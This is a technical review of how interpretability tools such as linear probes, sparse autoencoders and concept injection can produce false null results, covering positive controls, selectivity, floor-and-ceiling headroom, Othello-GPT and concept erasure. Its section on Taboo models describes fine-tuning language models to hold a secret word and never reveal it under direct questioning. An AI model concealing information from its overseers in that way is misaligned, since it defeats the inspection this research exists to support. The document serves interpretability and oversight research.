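1. Save those hidden states, and fix the tool's settings and its threshold for reporting a find.
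2. Build a vector for the missing content from texts that played no part in training the tool, and check that it changes the model's behaviour as expected.
3. Add the vector to the saved states at rising strengths, for example α = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and run the tool each time.
4. Repeat this with random vectors and with vectors for unrelated concepts.
5. Record how often the tool finds the right content at each strength. The strength at which it does so 95% of the time is its limit of detection for these states.
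6. Compare this limit with natural cases, by measuring how far hidden states lie along the vector in texts that are openly about the content.

Bazzani and Mossing carried out much of this procedure. They added vectors for 58 concepts at several strengths and had a second model judge whether the tool's descriptions mentioned the concept. But they used ordinary web texts, so their results don't give the limit of detection for any particular null result.

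The fourth step is necessary because an injection can raise a tool's score without the tool recognising the content. Hahami, Sinha and Jain found an example in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), using the model's own answer as the reading tool. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected an injected thought, the injection made "yes" more likely. But at all 40 combinations of layer and strength, it shifted the model towards "yes" by almost exactly as much for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Without those other questions, they might have concluded that the model could detect injections.

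A linear probe measures how far a hidden state lies along one direction, so a spike raises its score by a predictable amount, α × r × cos θ, where α is the spike's strength, r is the typical length of a hidden state, and θ is the angle between the spike and the probe's direction. Suppose r is 100 and the probe's score has a standard deviation of 2 when the content is absent. Under the 3.29σ rule from analytical chemistry, the score has to rise by about 6.6 for the probe to find the content 95% of the time. That takes a strength of 0.13 if cos θ is 0.5, but 1.3 if cos θ is 0.05, which would make the spike longer than the hidden state.

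For the same geometric reason, the vector needs its own source of texts. If researchers build it from the probe's training examples, its direction will tend to match the probe's, and the probe will pass the check almost automatically.

Very strong spikes aren't informative either if they disrupt the model. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that two models' answers became less coherent as the added vector got stronger, and they left incoherent answers out of their detection rates. Disruption matters most when researchers add the vector at an early layer or use the model's answers as the reading tool.

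The main weakness of a spike-in test is that the model may naturally store the content differently from how researchers add it. As a toy case, suppose a property holds exactly when two coordinates are equal, and the average hidden state is the same whether or not it holds. The difference between the two averages is then zero, so there is no true concept vector. With a limited number of examples, though, noise would leave a small difference, and scaling it to length 1 would make it look like any other concept vector. A probe could easily find this vector after researchers added it, yet miss the real property every time. The behavioural check in the second step should catch this mistake.

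Lindsey warns that concept injection puts models in an unnatural setting, and that it is unclear how the results apply under ordinary conditions. Rubin and colleagues added a vector to one of nine sentences in a prompt and trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. A large disturbance can therefore spread through a network and remain readable even if the network has not processed its meaning, so a detection should count only if the tool can distinguish the content it is meant to find from other injected vectors of the same size.

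If a tool misses a spike as strong as the natural content in a spike-in test, its null result on those states is not good evidence that the content is absent. If it finds weak spikes, it is sensitive to content stored along that vector, but it may still miss the natural content if that takes another form.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Model organisms avoid artificial additions during the reading, because the content comes from the model's own weights. The Taboo models of Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, are named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Cywiński and colleagues built 20 of them, each with its own secret word, in four steps:

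1. They drew a secret word, such as "moon", from a list of 1,000 common English nouns. Each word had to be a single token.
2. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write conversations in which an assistant gives hints about the word. The hints could be riddles, facts about the word's origin or descriptions of the thing itself. The user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint, and never says the word.
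3. They checked the conversations and excluded any that contained the word or a close variant such as "moons".
4. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 9B on the remaining conversations.

The secret word appears neither in the fine-tuning data nor in the prompt, so the model can learn to give good hints only by picking up what the training hints have in common. The "moon" model, for example, described itself as "a solitary traveler in the night sky". Because the training examples contain only hints and rejected guesses, the model also learns not to reveal the word. Cywiński and colleagues asked each model for its word directly in ten different ways, and none revealed it.

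There is independent evidence that the Taboo models have learned their words. A second language model, shown only a single response with a hint, guessed the word 54.5% of the time. For 95% of the Taboo models, it guessed correctly from at least one of ten responses. The hints therefore carry enough information to identify the word, but a model could produce them from a set of associations (night, round and borrowed light for "moon") without representing the word itself.

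In a second, more direct test, Cywiński and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and let the model complete it. The models gave the correct word 57.5% of the time after three rounds of hints, but only 2% of the time with no hints beforehand. The models can therefore often produce the word, but how easily depends on the preceding text. The experiment doesn't show which layers or tokens contain the word while the model is writing a hint.

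### Facts in the prompt

The easiest source of known content is the prompt. A researcher can write "The key is in the red box", add a few unrelated sentences, and look for "red" in later hidden states. They can also use facts that the model has to work out, such as the sum of two numbers. These states come from an unmodified model performing ordinary tasks, so they are the most realistic controls. But the researcher knows only the input, and can't be sure that the hidden state the tool reads contains the fact or the result of the calculation.

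Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The prompt named the word, but the hidden states on the sentence's tokens represented it only in certain layers. Testing a working tool at the wrong layer would have made it seem unable to detect the word. The hidden states also represented the word, though less strongly, when the prompt told the model *not* to think about it.

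Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly, but some correct answers are guesses. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-choice questions right, and it either represents the relevant fact and answers correctly or picks an option at random. It then represents the fact for 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40%, getting a quarter of those right. So 10 of every 70 correct answers, or 14%, are guesses. A tool that perfectly detects the fact would find nothing in these cases, and researchers would wrongly estimate its sensitivity at 86% instead of 100%.

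### Content given to a model may not be represented

A model doesn't necessarily represent everything in its input, and assuming that it does is the most serious mistake in building a positive control. Lindner and colleagues, for example, trained a version of their "x"-counting network to use 8 coordinates instead of 14. It kept the information about "x" but discarded the coordinates for the other letters, which the task doesn't require, so its hidden states no longer distinguish an "a" from a "c". A probe that can't tell the two letters apart in this network is working correctly, but a researcher who used them as a positive control would wrongly blame the probe.

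It is harder to tell whether content is present in a language model's hidden representations. On the Taboo models, Cywiński and colleagues found that the logit lens ranked the secret word first in 16.5% of responses, averaging over all of a response's tokens at layer 32. This score alone doesn't establish the tool's sensitivity, because we don't know how many responses had the word present at that layer. The sensitivity was 16.5% if all of them did, but 33% if only half did.

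In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) built their own Taboo models from Qwen3-8B. They subtracted the original model's average hidden state from the Taboo model's and applied the output layer to the difference. When the models were giving hints, the secret word usually ranked high. When they refused to reveal it or answered an unrelated question, the word sometimes ranked little better than with shuffled labels, particularly in models trained to refuse. Treating every hidden state of a Taboo model as a positive control would therefore be risky.

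Linear probes, in contrast, identified the word almost perfectly in every situation. But Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the probes' training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning leaves many small changes in a model, so a probe could have learned to identify the word from changes specific to each model. Researchers could rule this out by training several models for each word and testing the probe only on models that weren't used to train it.

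Positive controls therefore need evidence from outside the tool that the content is present where the tool reads. The model's behaviour can provide some of this evidence. If a model reliably answers "red" when asked about the key, the information must have reached the final hidden state before the answer. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing. In one of Rubin and colleagues' experiments, on an early training stage of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, a probe at layer 24 identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. The model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance for nine sentences.

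Activation patching can show that the hidden state at a particular layer and token contains known content. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ only in whether the key is in the red box or the blue box, then copies that hidden state from the "blue" run into the "red" run. If the answer changes from red to blue, the copied state contained information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers used it. The model produced this state from an ordinary prompt, so the researcher didn't introduce the content with an artificial vector. An unchanged answer is inconclusive, because the model may be using a copy of the information stored elsewhere.

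Choosing controls by their effect on behaviour can also inflate the estimate of a tool's sensitivity. States that change the model's answer probably carry the content more strongly than states that don't. A tool that finds the content in 95% of the states that change the answer may do much worse when the content is present but too weak to change what the model writes.

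## What are the lowest and highest scores a probe could have reached?

A probe's score alone doesn't show how much the probe learned from the hidden states. A score of 97% is unimpressive if a probe could reach 96% using simple facts about the input, and a score of 40% may be close to the best possible with the data. Researchers therefore need to know what a probe could score without the content they are looking for, and the highest score it could reach with the full input.

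### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough training examples can learn a task by itself, even if the model hasn't. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

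| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

The two probes were equally accurate on parts of speech, but the nonlinear one could also memorise arbitrary labels almost perfectly. The nonlinear probe's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

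On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe was clearly more accurate than their bilinear probe, the simplest kind they used for pairs of words. It still scored 92.8% against 91.0% after they tuned both for selectivity. They suggest that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about grammar. Because a more powerful probe misses less, a researcher should use one to support a claim that information is absent, with enough examples to train it properly. But a powerful probe may succeed by learning the task itself, so a selective probe is better for claiming that information is present.

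Selectivity can also reveal a false null. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. A probe with one hidden layer labelled parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy from ELMo and 97.1% from the untrained network. Accuracy alone therefore suggests that ELMo's second layer added nothing, but selectivity was 8.8 for ELMo and 1.6 for the untrained network. Their explanation is that individual words were harder to recognise in ELMo's second layer, so the probe must have relied on other information about parts of speech there.

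Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are poor imitations of language tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.5% on the control task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that random labels keep the answer out of the hidden states, since a state that identifies the word also determines the word's random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with a probe's help, and reports that this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

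Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activation patching with a given hidden state would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the written reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that position could not help a probe beat it. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

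### What the hidden state adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can make useful content look absent. Suppose a hidden state records a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe that sees only the word will score higher than a probe that sees only the hidden state. The difference is negative, although the state contains exactly the information that the word lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline B to both probes and the hidden state H to only one:

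gain = score(B and H) − score(B alone)

In RoBERTa, another earlier language model, subtracting the baseline score from the probe's score suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers.

Conditional probing estimates a quantity called usable information, or V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define for a chosen set of probes V:

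I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the lowest average surprise that any probe in V can achieve without seeing the representation R, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest with R. The difference between them is the usable information, which equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. In the earlier toy case, where a property holds exactly when two coordinates are equal, the mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information for logistic regression is zero. Computation can also increase usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but lets a reader predict things that were impractical to work out before.

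Whether a result looks like a null can depend on whether we subtract the baseline's score or condition on the baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict that a model will answer a logic question correctly. A baseline using the model's output probabilities and six facts about the question reached an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Subtraction would give a gain of only 0.002, but adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the score by about 0.05. Under the plan fixed in advance, even this result counted as unresolved.

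The same experiment showed a practical problem with conditional probing. Each hidden state had 24,576 dimensions and the baseline had only a few, so the first combined probe gave the baseline almost no weight and scored like a probe on the hidden states alone. Compressing the hidden states before adding the baseline fixed this.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A baseline gives a probe's score a lower reference point, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds an upper one. Most of the scores are R², the share of a target's variance that a probe's predictions account for. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1.

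The method starts with a choice of target T, restricted information O and full information I. O contains the simple inputs that a researcher wants to discount, and I contains everything the network receives. The two reference points are:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target for someone who knows O, and E averages it over all cases. The floor is therefore the best R² anyone could reach from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best anyone could reach from the full input. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. Garg then rescales the probe's score:

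U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 if the probe does no better than the simple inputs allow, and 1 if it recovers everything that the full input adds. A probe can't score above the true ceiling, because the network computes its hidden states from the input. It can score below the floor, making U negative, if the network has discarded some of the simple information or the probe can't read it.

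Garg applied the method to scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. The target was a measure of how precisely the data reveal a gene's activity, and the simple input was sequencing depth, or how thoroughly the laboratory sampled each cell. On one dataset, the probe's R² was 0.81 and depth alone reached 0.60, so U was 0.57. On another, the probe's R² was 0.57 and depth alone reached 0.13, so U was 0.52. The probe therefore recovered a similar share of the headroom in both datasets, although the raw scores make scGPT seem to represent the target much better in the first.

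### A score that fell because the data became less informative

Garg's main experiment used small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Each example contained 32 studies of the same effect. For each study, the network received an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. The true effect also varied between studies by an amount τ², which the network never saw. The best way to combine the studies gives each one the weight

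wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The probe's target was log S₁, where S₁ is the sum of these weights and measures how much the studies together reveal about the effect. To compute it, the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. Garg therefore based the floor on the sampling variances alone and the ceiling on the variances and estimates together. A probe that scores above the floor must be using information the network took from the estimates.

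Garg then tested the networks on data in which sampling noise was more important. Its median share of a study's total variance rose from 0.31 to 0.71. The largest network's prediction error became 12 times as large, and the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks as though the hidden states had lost information. Because Garg had generated the data, the exact floor and ceiling could be calculated for both conditions:

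| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the shifted data, even a perfect analyst with the full input could score only 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. The small rise in U is well within the variation between training runs, so it isn't evidence that the hidden states improved. A probe for τ² itself showed the same pattern, with R² falling from 0.64 to 0.34 while U went from 0.84 to 0.85.

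Conditional probing alone would have been misleading. With linear probes, the gain from adding the hidden state to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain as a share of the headroom stayed at 0.95.

A stable U doesn't show that the network used the information equally well on the shifted data. Compared with the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ², the network's error rose from 3% higher to about twice as high. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because the network had to infer τ² from noisier data. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ², so it is unclear how much of the increase was avoidable.

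### When a low score is not evidence of missing information

Headroom can disappear in two ways. Garg calls the first weak target sensitivity, which means that the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity Z that the network has to infer. In the meta-analysis, Z is τ². Suppose the sampling variances ranged from 10 to 100 while τ² ranged from 0 to 0.5. Changing τ² would then alter each weight by less than 5%, so anyone who knew the sampling variances could predict the target almost perfectly. The floor would rise towards the ceiling. Garg proves that

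headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

L(O) is the most that the target can change per unit of Z, for given simple inputs.

The second is weak identification, where the additional evidence X reveals little about Z. With only two noisy studies, for example, the scatter between the estimates would give hardly any indication of τ². The ceiling would fall towards the floor, however strongly the target depended on τ². The corresponding limit is

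headroom ≤ M² × I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

M is the largest range over which Z can move the target, and I(X; Z | O) is the information that the evidence adds about Z, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Both mechanisms could have operated in Garg's experiment, but weak identification caused most of the loss. The ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by 0.08.

If the ceiling is barely above the floor, a low score is not evidence that the hidden states lack the information. Suppose a probe reaches an R² of 0.10. With the floor and ceiling of Garg's original data, U would be 0.11, so the probe would have missed almost nine-tenths of what the estimates add. If the floor were 0.09 and the ceiling 0.12, U would be 0.33, but an error of 0.02 in the probe's score could put U anywhere from −0.33 to 1, so the probe might have recovered everything available or nothing. A more powerful probe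 wouldn't help, because no probe could score much above the floor.

A low U is more informative when there is plenty of headroom, but it still applies only to the probes the researcher tried. Garg estimates ceilings by fitting several kinds of linear and nonlinear decoder to the full input. This is a partial positive control, because a high ceiling shows that the labels, the number of examples and the decoders are good enough to find the information in the input. It doesn't show that the decoders can extract the information from the form in which the network stores it.

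Researchers can give a probe more room to outperform simple methods by choosing data on which simple cues fail. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a user's query requires, and tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for two classifiers that used only the text. The study of logic questions found a clearer difference when it compared correct answers with wrong ones in 73 pairs. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of the pairs, while the output probabilities and question features did so in only 52%.

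In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe identified whether a question concerned events after a model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy. But classifiers that used only the text reached 94.0% to 95.2%, because the year mentioned in the question usually gave the answer away. The paper treats the probe's score as a check that the questions were built correctly, not as evidence about the model's internal states.

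### Four earlier claims about language models

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known probing studies. Here the restricted information was a surface description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences in a place name. The text contains everything the model received, so these floors measure what simple decoders can learn from it using only the probe's training examples. The headroom above them is what the model adds through knowledge or computation. Garg set the ceiling to 1, which is exact only for the board game Othello, where the moves determine the board.

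| Target | Measure | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of world places | R² | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Location of US places | R² | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Location of New York City places | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Othello discs as black or white, linear probe | accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello discs as mine or theirs, linear probe | accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
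| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age, gender, education and status | accuracy | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.24 to 0.27 |

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. Spelling alone predicts locations surprisingly well, but their probes scored far above that floor for the world and the United States. For New York City, where place names often include boroughs and numbers, the better of the two published scores was 0.36, which is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. These scores therefore can't show whether the model represents where places in the city are.

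For Othello, Garg used a network that other researchers had trained on lists of moves. A move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour, so Garg set the floor by assigning each disc to the player who placed it, ignoring later flips. A linear probe for black and white discs scored below this floor. But another linear probe, trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent, recovered 92% of the headroom. The first probe's low score was therefore not evidence that the network had failed to track the flips.

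Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a consistent direction. On statements comparing two numbers, wording alone predicted the truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on them shows little about the model. Transfer to a different kind of statement is stronger evidence. Probes trained on number comparisons identified true Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, while a text classifier trained the same way performed at chance.

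Another transfer shows that a probe can score very low even when the information is present. A probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, trained on statements that one number is larger than another, was right only 7% of the time on statements that one number is smaller. Reversing all its answers would have made it right 93% of the time. The text classifier got all of these statements wrong, because the cues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. Garg doesn't calculate U when the floor is this far below chance.

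Chen and colleagues had used probes to read users' characteristics from Llama-2-Chat. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations while playing users with given characteristics, so the wording revealed those characteristics. All four published scores in the table lay within the floor's confidence intervals. The values of U are too unstable to interpret because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' characteristics.

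### How errors in the floor and ceiling distort U

An estimated ceiling or floor that is too low inflates U. When Garg used only linear decoders in the meta-analysis, the estimated ceiling for log S₁ on the original data was 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82. The linear probe's R² of 0.60 then gave a U of 0.95, as if the hidden states had kept almost everything. With the exact floor and ceiling, U is only 0.73.

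Setting the ceiling to 1 can instead make a probe look worse than it is. Another probe on the smaller Llama-2 model predicted the dates of news headlines with an R² of 0.56, against a floor of 0.45. With a ceiling of 1, U is about 0.2. But many headlines don't contain enough clues to date them exactly. If the best possible R² were 0.70, U would be 0.44. A low U based on an assumed ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information.

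The result also depends on which simple inputs a researcher discounts. When Garg's floor for Othello used only the move number and the square's position, the linear black-and-white probe had a U of 0.33 instead of −0.30. Garg recommends choosing the target and the information sets before looking at the probe's scores. If no single baseline is obvious, researchers should report several, each containing more information than the last.

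Any significance test should account for the uncertainty in an estimated floor. In Braun's search for traces of training data, one result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. After he included the uncertainty in the baseline he had subtracted, the p-value rose to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

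## When have tools missed information because it was stored in another form?

A probe can score badly even when there is plenty of headroom, because the network may store the content in a form the probe can't read. In the best-known example, two research teams trained linear probes on the same Othello network within a year of each other and got opposite results because they labelled the discs differently.

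### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network was not given the rules or shown a board. It received only the names of the squares in the order of play, such as "A4", and had to predict the next square.

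After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to find out whether the network kept track of the board. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for 47% of squares. Linear probes were wrong for 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong for only 1.7% to 11.3% on the trained network, but for about 26% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board did not have "a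 simple linear form".

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe with these labels misclassified only 0.4% of squares at the best layer. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the eight layers, with Nanda and colleagues' accuracies converted to error rates.

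| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% to 23.1% | 25.0% to 37.8% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 1.7% to 11.3% | 1.3% to 36.6% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 0.4% to 9.1% |

The two teams report somewhat different figures for the same kind of probe, so it is safest to compare figures within a column. Garg later calculated very different shares of the headroom for these same two sets of labels.

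The network contains the mine/yours directions and also uses them to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the hidden states to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors (missing or illegal moves) without the change and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' earlier method, which adjusted the hidden states step by step until a nonlinear probe decoded the altered board, averaged 0.12 errors.

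*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes could read whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, with error rates of 0.5% to 9.2%. It suggests that the network might use this form because the rules for a legal move depend only on that distinction, not on which side is black. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

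### Why the linear probe failed

A disc's colour depends on two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. There are four combinations:

| The disc is | Player to move | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| mine | black | black |
| mine | white | white |
| yours | black | white |
| yours | white | black |

A disc is white exactly when one of the statements "the disc is mine" and "black is to move" is true and the other is false, a relation called exclusive-or. This matches the earlier toy case, where a property holds exactly when two coordinates are equal. Here the property is that the disc is black, and the coordinates are m (+1 for mine, −1 for yours) and t (+1 when black is to move, −1 when white is).

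A linear probe can only compute a score of the form

am + bt + c

and call the disc black if the score is positive. The two black cases have scores of a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two white cases have scores of a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. To get all four right, the black scores would have to add up to a positive number and the white scores to a negative one, which is impossible.

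A linear boundary can classify three of the four cases correctly. The score m + t − 1 is positive only when the disc is mine and black is to move, so its only mistake is to label a disc white when it is the opponent's and white is to move. But logistic regression minimises average log loss rather than the number of mistakes, and this score assigns high confidence to the wrong answer in that case. If all four cases are equally common, using the score directly gives an average log loss of 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for predicting 50% every time, so logistic regression stays at chance, as in the toy case.

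The real linear probes did better than chance because their task included recognising empty squares, which is easy. Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves.

A researcher who had tried only linear probes with black and white labels might have concluded that Othello-GPT barely tracks the board. The nonlinear probe showed that this null result was false, but a simpler positive control would also have revealed its cause. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe trained only on those turns should read the colours almost perfectly, and so should one trained only on white's turns, where "white" and "mine" are the same. If linear probes succeed on each half of the data but fail on the whole, they must be missing something that changes between the halves.

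Accurate predictions of legal moves would have been a weaker control, because they don't prove that the network represents the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the full board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves late in the game, when few squares remain empty.

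### Erasure guarantees that a linear probe finds nothing

Sometimes researchers want a linear probe to fail. Concept erasure changes hidden states so that they no longer reveal a chosen property, such as the gender of the person a text describes, while changing everything else as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for doing this against linear methods. The simplest version uses the correct label z of each hidden state x:

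x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (z − E[z])

Σ_xz is the covariance between the hidden states and the label, Σ_zz⁺ is the inverse of the label's variance, and E[z] is the label's average. For a yes-or-no property, the formula shifts the two groups of hidden states so that their averages are equal. For example, if two groups of equal size average 2 and 6 on some coordinate, the formula raises the first group by 2 and lowers the second by 2.

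The usual version learns from labelled examples and then works on unlabelled hidden states. It rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that separates the average states of the two classes, and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a yes-or-no property, this removes at most one of possibly thousands of directions.

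Once the two groups have the same average state, no linear probe can achieve a lower average cross-entropy loss than a constant guess. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average state, so both groups get the same average score. Because cross-entropy is convex, replacing every score with that average can't raise the average loss. Every state then has the same score, which amounts to a constant guess.

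This null result is very weak evidence that the property is gone. In the four Othello cases, the black and white discs both average zero on both coordinates. LEACE therefore has no difference in means to remove and leaves the states unchanged, so a nonlinear probe can still get every colour right.

Even linear methods can extract something, because the guarantee covers only convex losses. The linear cut gets three of four colours right on these same states. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that linear scores can also remain informative as measured by AUROC. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a member of the second group scores lower 75% of the time. Reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

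Erasing a property across all the data can also leave it readable within parts of the data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure across the whole dataset from erasure that holds within each category of a task. In the Othello example, applying LEACE separately to black's turns and white's turns would remove the coordinate m, and the colour with it. Other methods are designed to make the hidden states fully statistically independent of the property, which would prevent nonlinear probes from recovering it too.

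Researchers who want to claim that they have removed a property should therefore test with a tool that can find what LEACE leaves behind. One positive control is a set of artificial states that contain an exclusive-or like the Othello colours. A linear probe fails this control, so its null result can't support a claim of complete removal. On real hidden states, researchers should check that a nonlinear probe finds the property before erasure, using the same number of training examples as they will use afterwards. If the probe then fails on the erased states, the failure is at least not due to too little data or poor training.

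### Content that needs more than one direction

A probe can also miss information stored across several directions if its labels don't match how the content is arranged. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle, using two coordinates. A researcher numbers the days from 0 to 6 and trains a linear probe to predict the number. Its R² can't exceed about 0.66, because days 6 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering. The hidden states then appear to lack a third of the information, even though they fully identify the day, since each day has its own point on the circle.

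A linear classifier with a separate score for each day identifies every day correctly from the same two coordinates. Each of the seven points lies further out in its own direction than the other six do, so the right day always gets the highest score. The researcher could discover the problem by running both probes on an artificial circle known to encode the day.

### Sparse autoencoder features that stay silent

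Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have another way of missing content that a linear probe can read. In symbols, an SAE's approximation of a hidden state h is:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction of a learned feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training favors a close approximation with few active features. Researchers who have found a feature for a concept may conclude that the concept is absent when the feature is inactive.

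Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to use few features at once can leave a feature inactive on a word it should mark. Suppose a model marks words that start with S by adding a direction s to the hidden state, and marks the word "short" by adding a direction w. Its state on "short" is then s + w. An SAE with one feature for s and another for w needs both to be active on this word. If the second feature's direction is s + w instead, that feature alone approximates the state just as closely. Training therefore favours an SAE whose "starts with S" feature is active on other S-words but not on "short".

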